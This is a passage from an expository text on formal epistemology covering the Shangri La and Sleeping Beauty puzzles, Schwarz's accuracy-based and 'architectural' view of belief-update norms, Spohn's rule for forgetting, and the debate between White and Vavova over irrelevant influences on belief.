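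But Elga also thinks Jill may be able to keep her belief in God after accepting all this, if the treatment changed her standards and the belief still fits them. The guardians could try something similar by making the traveller think a vivid memory of a journey outweighs any film or confession. If she applied this standard consistently, Elga's view seems to let her keep trusting her memory of the mountains while accepting that the guardians chose the standard for her. That is harder to accept than his verdict about Jill, because the guardians can show the traveller which road she took, whereas Jill's parents can't show her whether there is a God.

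## Why the timing of the implant matters

*What if I went by the Sea?* has the guardians implant a Sea traveller's belief just before she enters, so that she passes for a Mountain traveller. A later implant would give Mountain travellers a clue about their own route. Suppose all travellers follow Arntzenius and adopt a credence of 1/2 in heads at the gate, and a minute later the guardians make those who came by the Sea nearly certain of heads. A Mountain traveller can then notice that her own credence is still 1/2. It would be near 1 if she had come by the Sea, so she must have come by the Mountains.

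Implanting the credence too early doesn't work either, because the Sea traveller can still see the ocean. Suppose the guardians set her credence in the Mountains to 0.99 an hour before she arrives. If she thinks the view in front of her is a thousand times more likely on the coast road, her credence in the Mountains will drop to about 0.09 as soon as she looks up. If the guardians wait until the last moment, both travellers reach the gate sure of the Mountains and then drop to a credence of 1/2, so neither learns anything from noticing her credence.

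Conservative travellers don't revise their beliefs at the gate, so a late implant creates no such contrast. A Mountain traveller is sure of her route all along. But if the guardians change a Sea traveller's credence after she enters, she might remember being sure a minute ago that she had come by the Sea, so they would have to remove that memory too.

### Whether the Mountain traveller can settle on a credence

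Suppose the guardians act late and make every Sea traveller certain of heads. A Mountain traveller goes by her present evidence, introspects perfectly and knows how the other travellers reason. She notices that her credence in heads is 1/2, concludes that she came by the Mountains and becomes certain of it. She now has the same credence in heads as the Sea travellers. If her only evidence is what she can introspect at this moment, she can't infer her route from her certainty, so she should return to 1/2. But she can then infer again from that credence that she came by the Mountains.

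More generally, let s be the credence in heads that the guardians maintain in the Sea travellers, and let x be the Mountain traveller's credence in heads. If x differs from s, only a Mountain traveller could have that credence, so x should be 1. If x equals s, her evidence is neutral, so x should be 1/2.

| Credence the guardians give Sea travellers | Stable credences for a Mountain traveller |
|---|---|
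| 1 | None |
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 and 1 |

So if she has perfect introspection, she can settle on a credence unless the guardians implant complete certainty. Ordinary people probably can't tell a credence of 0.99 from a credence of 1, so the second row would be as bad for them as the first.

Remembering that her credence was 1/2 a moment ago would solve the problem, provided the guardians haven't given the Sea travellers the same memory. The memory would be evidence that she came by the Mountains, so she could stay certain. Someone who conditionalizes doesn't need the memory. Once she has learned from her credence of 1/2 which way she came, she expects to find herself certain, so noticing her certainty gives her no reason to change her mind.

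The guardians also have to maintain the credences they implant in Sea travellers. If they implant certainty once and then leave, a Sea traveller who introspects will notice that she is certain when an untouched traveller would be at 1/2. She can infer that someone has tampered with her, and so that she came by the Sea. Her credence in heads then drops to 0, while the Mountain traveller's rises to 1. Both travellers are right, and both credences are stable, because each now occurs on only one route.

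### Choosing the response in advance

So far, the traveller has responded to whatever she found inside. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz asks which update disposition she should choose beforehand if she wants her later credence about the route to be as accurate as possible. He discusses six cases, the last two about a robot.

| Case | Who chooses, and from what standpoint | Can beliefs about the route survive the gate? | Best plan |
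|---|---|---|---|
| I | A traveller on the mountain road | Yes | Stay confident of the Mountains |
| II | A traveller on the coast road who expects false Mountain memories | Yes | Stay confident of the Sea |
| III | A traveller on the mountain road | No | Become confident of the Mountains |
| IV | A traveller before the toss | No | Give each route 1/2 |
| V | Robot designers, judged by how the coin actually lands | No | Make the robot certain of its actual route |
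| VI | Robot designers, judged from an ur-prior | No | Make the robot give each route 1/2 |

In the first two cases, the traveller knows which road she is on and expects no relevant news, so she should plan to keep her belief.

In the third case, the gate makes her new beliefs about the journey independent of her old ones. She can't plan to keep whatever she believes now, and she knows that her evidence inside will be the same on either route. But she can still plan to become confident of the Mountains when she receives that evidence. If a plan would give her credence x in the Mountains, she expects a Brier loss of (1 − x)², because she is certain that she is on the mountain road. A plan with x = 1 therefore has an expected loss of 0. That plan would make her badly wrong if she were on the coast road, but she knows that she isn't. Schwarz adds that this holds even if a coin toss could easily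 have sent her there.

Before the toss, she has to consider both roads, so her expected loss is ½(1 − x)² + ½x². The smallest possible value is 0.25, when x is 1/2. The loss is 0.5 if she plans to become certain of either road.

Someone who makes this plan can foresee that she will regret it as soon as she knows her road. On the mountain road, she expects a loss of 0.25 from her plan and would prefer the plan from the third case, with a loss of 0. Schwarz sees nothing wrong with this, since a decision that is rational given some information is often irrational given more. Her regret ends at the gate, where her credence returns to 1/2 and the plan again looks best to her. The traveller who chose on the mountain road doesn't regret her plan, because she is certain of the Mountains both before and after she enters and thinks the plan left her with a true belief.

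This assumes that the gate removes her beliefs but not the disposition she has chosen. Travellers on the coast road would choose to become certain of the Sea, so their choice would carry information about their route into Shangri La. A reset would erase that information. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz points out that the watcher in Three Chests can't protect what she learns by choosing a different disposition after seeing the treasure, because the reset gives her the disposition she would have chosen if the chest had been empty. If the guardians reset Sea travellers in the same way, everyone who chooses a disposition on the road ends up certain of the Mountains. If a fair coin decides the route, about half of them are wrong, although each Mountain traveller is right to expect no loss from her own plan.

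Schwarz also uses the fourth case to defend his claim that the traveller in the third case has knowledge without evidence. In the fourth case, the traveller planned before the toss and arrives unsure of her route, and her uncertainty seems to fit her evidence. If travellers can't introspect their beliefs, the traveller in the third case, who planned on the road, has the same evidence about the journey. So the third traveller has no evidence for her certainty.

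### Norms as designs

In the fifth case, designers are building a robot that will travel to Shangri La. A coin toss decides whether it goes by the Mountains (heads) or the Sea (tails), and passing through the gate will wipe its memory of the journey. Since the designers don't know how the coin will land, they would do best to make the robot unsure which route it took. But Schwarz asks why their ignorance should matter to which design is *in fact* optimal. The most accurate robot is one that becomes certain of the Mountains if the coin lands heads, or of the Sea if it lands tails.

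By this standard, the best robot would be certain of every truth, whatever its sensors detected. Nobody would call that rationality, so Schwarz changes the question in the sixth case. He judges a design by its expected accuracy under a rational ur-prior. He assumes a measure of accuracy, such as the Brier measure, on which a rational credence function assigns itself higher expected accuracy than any other. The robot should therefore start with the ur-prior and normally conditionalize on what it learns. At the gate it can't, because the relevant beliefs are gone. Schwarz assumes that the robot can use earlier evidence only through the beliefs it formed from that evidence, so it will arrive in the same state on either route. The ur-prior gives the routes equal probability, so the robot should become unsure which one it took.

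Schwarz suggests that an epistemically *ideal* agent would keep its knowledge of the route, while an epistemically *rational* one would lose it. This has the odd consequence that the traveller on the mountain road should plan to update irrationally, by becoming certain of the Mountains. His explanation is that she has information that the ur-prior doesn't include. Similarly, if a better-informed friend could decide how your credences will change, she would make you confident of what she knows, even if you had no evidence for it.

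The traveller's plan can be irrational even though she knows it will make her more accurate. She would end up certain of the Mountains even if she had seen the ocean, just as the dogmatic Beauty becomes certain of heads however the coin lands.

In 2025, Schwarz called this an "architectural" reading of epistemic norms, which treats them as partial construction manuals for ideal agents. On this reading, conditionalization requires a disposition that would make the agent's new credence match the old conditional one whatever the agent learned, so a match that just happens to occur isn't enough. Since no disposition can distinguish the two journeys after a reset, an architectural norm has to allow for the reset even if the coin lands heads.

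Schwarz suspects that this reading explains much of the resistance to externalism, the view that what a person should believe can depend on facts she cannot detect. Some externalists would tell her to believe that a wall is red if it is red, but not if it is white and lit red. If she can't tell these cases apart, nobody could build her to follow that advice.

### A reset that has not happened yet

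Schwarz's *Noûs* paper, *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, applies this method to a person whom experimenters may reset later. They wake Beauty on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they reset her that night and wake her in the same state on Tuesday. Schwarz asks how her Sunday beliefs should change by the time she wakes up.

If only Monday's beliefs mattered, she should wake up certain that it is Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. But if the coin landed tails, she would have the same beliefs on Tuesday and be certain of the wrong day. Schwarz thinks both awakenings should count, because her Sunday disposition determines her beliefs on both. He gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each and splits the tails weight equally between the two awakenings. The most accurate plan then gives her a credence of 1/2 in heads and 3/4 in Monday. Her expected Brier loss for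 the day is about 0.19, compared with 0.25 if she is always certain that it is Monday.

If she later learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. Philosophers call this position Lewisian halfing, after David Lewis. So a reset that may happen on Monday night affects what she should believe on Monday morning, before anyone has tampered with her mind.

Schwarz accepts that her evidence supports a different answer. When she wakes up, it could be Monday after heads, Monday after tails or Tuesday after tails. He thinks her evidence makes these equally probable, so it supports heads only to degree 1/3. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz traces the paper to a 2009 talk. He argued there that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if there are genuine norms on how beliefs change over time, and that 1/3 is right if there aren't.

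The answer of 1/2 also depends on averaging the accuracy of the two tails awakenings. If we add their scores instead, all three possible awakenings have equal weight, and the best credence in heads is 1/3. Schwarz objects to adding scores with a case in which a machine will teleport Fred overnight to one moon if a coin lands heads and to two moons if it lands tails. Nothing threatens Fred's reasoning and he learns nothing relevant, but on the additive measure his credence in tails should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If accuracy scores are positive, the additive measure also implies that many people with inaccurate beliefs could be epistemically better than one person with accurate beliefs, which Schwarz finds implausible.

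In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues that Schwarz's defence fails. He imagines that Beauty dreams before she wakes and has a credence of 1/2 in heads while dreaming. When she learns that she has been woken today, her credence should fall below 1/2, and with two further assumptions about her dreaming credences it should be 1/3. He says his argument against the halfers uses only principles that Lewisian halfers accept.

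*The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* (Spohn 2017) had also started from the moment before Beauty wakes up. Spohn says that people keep their beliefs while asleep, but that because Beauty has lost track of the day, her credence that it is Monday should be 1/2. The probability that she is about to wake up is then 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4, since she is bound to wake on Monday but will wake on Tuesday only after tails. The probability that she is about to wake up and that the coin landed heads is 1/4. When she wakes up, her credence in heads should therefore be (1/4) / (3/4), or 1/3.

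The two sides disagree partly about which earlier state to update. Schwarz starts from Sunday evening, when Beauty still knows what day it is. He objects that in some arguments for 1/3, her old credences constrain what she believes about the coin, but she has to work out the day from scratch. Spohn thinks the equal credences for Monday and Tuesday need no further argument, because Beauty has no information favouring either day.

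### What to believe after forgetting

Spohn uses forgetting to stand for any change of belief that isn't a response to evidence, including those caused by drugs or brainwashing. He calls such changes "arational" because people can't be praised or blamed for them. They can make a person more certain as well as less. For example, someone unsure whether her bus leaves at 10 or 11 may forget that 10 was a possibility and become sure that it leaves at 11.

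Under Spohn's rule of forgetting, a person whose credences change directly only in certain claims should keep her conditional credences given those claims and adjust her other beliefs to fit. The rule uses the same averaging as Jeffrey's rule, and Spohn defends the result as the smallest change the person can make. Like Rescorla's version of conditionalization, it covers how she should fit her other beliefs to an implanted credence, but not whether she should keep that credence.

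Spohn proposes that people judge whether each change in their opinions improves or worsens their epistemic position. A person who supposes that she will hold a certain opinion tomorrow should adopt it now if the change would improve her position and ignore it if the change would worsen her position. She should defer to an earlier opinion if she was in a better position when she held it. For example, if she has forgotten her dentist's appointment but learns that yesterday she believed it was on Tuesday, she should believe that again. Spohn allows no compromise between the earlier and later opinions for a single change.

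In Shangri La, Spohn agrees with Arntzenius that the traveller should return to a credence of 1/2, because she still remembers the credence she started with. If the route had depended on something other than a fair coin, and her initial credence in the Mountains had been 0.7, she should return to 0.7. If she has forgotten her initial credence, Spohn says her new credence may be anything. His solution therefore relies on an opinion she formed before the journey, which the guardians did not change.

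Patrick Hawley objected in 2013 that a Mountain traveller loses no information when she enters Shangri La. Spohn agrees, but thinks Hawley overlooks what she knows about how she would get her evidence. Before the toss, she was certain that she would end up with Mountain memories. Her credence in heads, given that she would have them, was therefore 1/2, and Spohn thinks it should be 1/2 when she arrives. Like the traveller who plans before the toss, he bases her final credence on her credences at the start of the journey and leaves out what she learned on the way.

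Spohn admits that this leaves a gap. His principles compare two times, but Shangri La has three, because the traveller's epistemic position improves when she sees the road and then worsens when she enters. This makes it hard to use his principles against someone who stays certain. When the traveller looks back, her credence in the Mountains should be the average of the credences she might have had on the road, weighted by how probable she now thinks each one is. That average is 1/2 if she thinks the two routes equally likely and 1 if she is certain that she came by the Mountains, so both credences meet the requirement. Spohn gets 1/2 by having her defer to her opinion before the toss, but a defender of the conservative principle would say that her opinion on the road was better informed.

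### Learning about the manipulation afterwards

A traveller who hears about the guardians only after she arrives can still correct her belief, as Beauty can if she learns about the experiment late. But this depends on a conditional credence she already has when she hears about them, her credence in the Mountains *given* the setup. If the guardians leave that at 1/2, her credence in the Mountains will return to 1/2, but they could prevent this by changing the conditional credence too.

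Beliefs from early childhood are harder to correct because there may be no earlier opinion to return to. Suppose a woman's parents taught her a claim H when she was four, and she is now 0.99 confident of it. She thinks there is a 2% chance that they would have taught her H whether or not it was true. Her credence in H is 1/2 on the assumption that they would have, and 1 on the assumption that they would not, which averages to 0.99. If she learns that they would have, her credence should drop to 1/2. Even the conservative principle allows this, because the news is relevant by her own standards. In this respect she is better off than the Sea traveller with an implanted credence, who knew about the guardians all along and so gets no news when she arrives.

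But her parents could also have taught her that H is almost certainly true however people come to believe it. Her credence in H would then be 0.99 even supposing that they would have taught it to her whether or not it was true, so learning about her upbringing wouldn't change it. She would no longer have the credence of 1/2 that served as an untampered prior.

People often raise a similar worry about upbringing when they say, "You just believe that because your parents do." White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, notes that the explanation for a belief can also justify it. He believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is a good reason to believe it. "Because my parents taught me" also explains a belief, but whether it justifies the belief depends on how the parents knew.

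*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Its main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realized that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between sentences that are true just because of what they mean and other truths. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, since having studied at Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

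Vavova argues that discovering an irrelevant influence on a belief should sometimes reduce a person's confidence in it, but not always. Irrelevant factors influence all our beliefs, so if they always undermined a belief, hardly any would be left. But if a woman learns that someone hypnotized her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt it, because the hypnosis is evidence that she has made a mistake, even though it has no bearing on which city is the capital. Vavova therefore rejects Ronald Dworkin's suggestion that someone with good reasons for a belief can simply count himself lucky that his upbringing led him to it.

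According to Vavova, White thinks that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they draw attention to other problems, such as disagreement. Cohen's discovery, for example, was partly that other intelligent philosophers disagreed with him. But even if the hypnotist had given everyone the same belief about Portland, so that nobody disagreed with the woman, learning about the hypnotist should still make her doubt the belief. White could reply that an unreliable source is one of these other problems, and then he and Vavova would agree about this case.

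Vavova doesn't claim to tell people exactly what to believe once they discover a bad influence. The woman can look up the capital of Maine in an atlas, but Cohen could only go through the arguments again, judging them in the way he had learned at Oxford.
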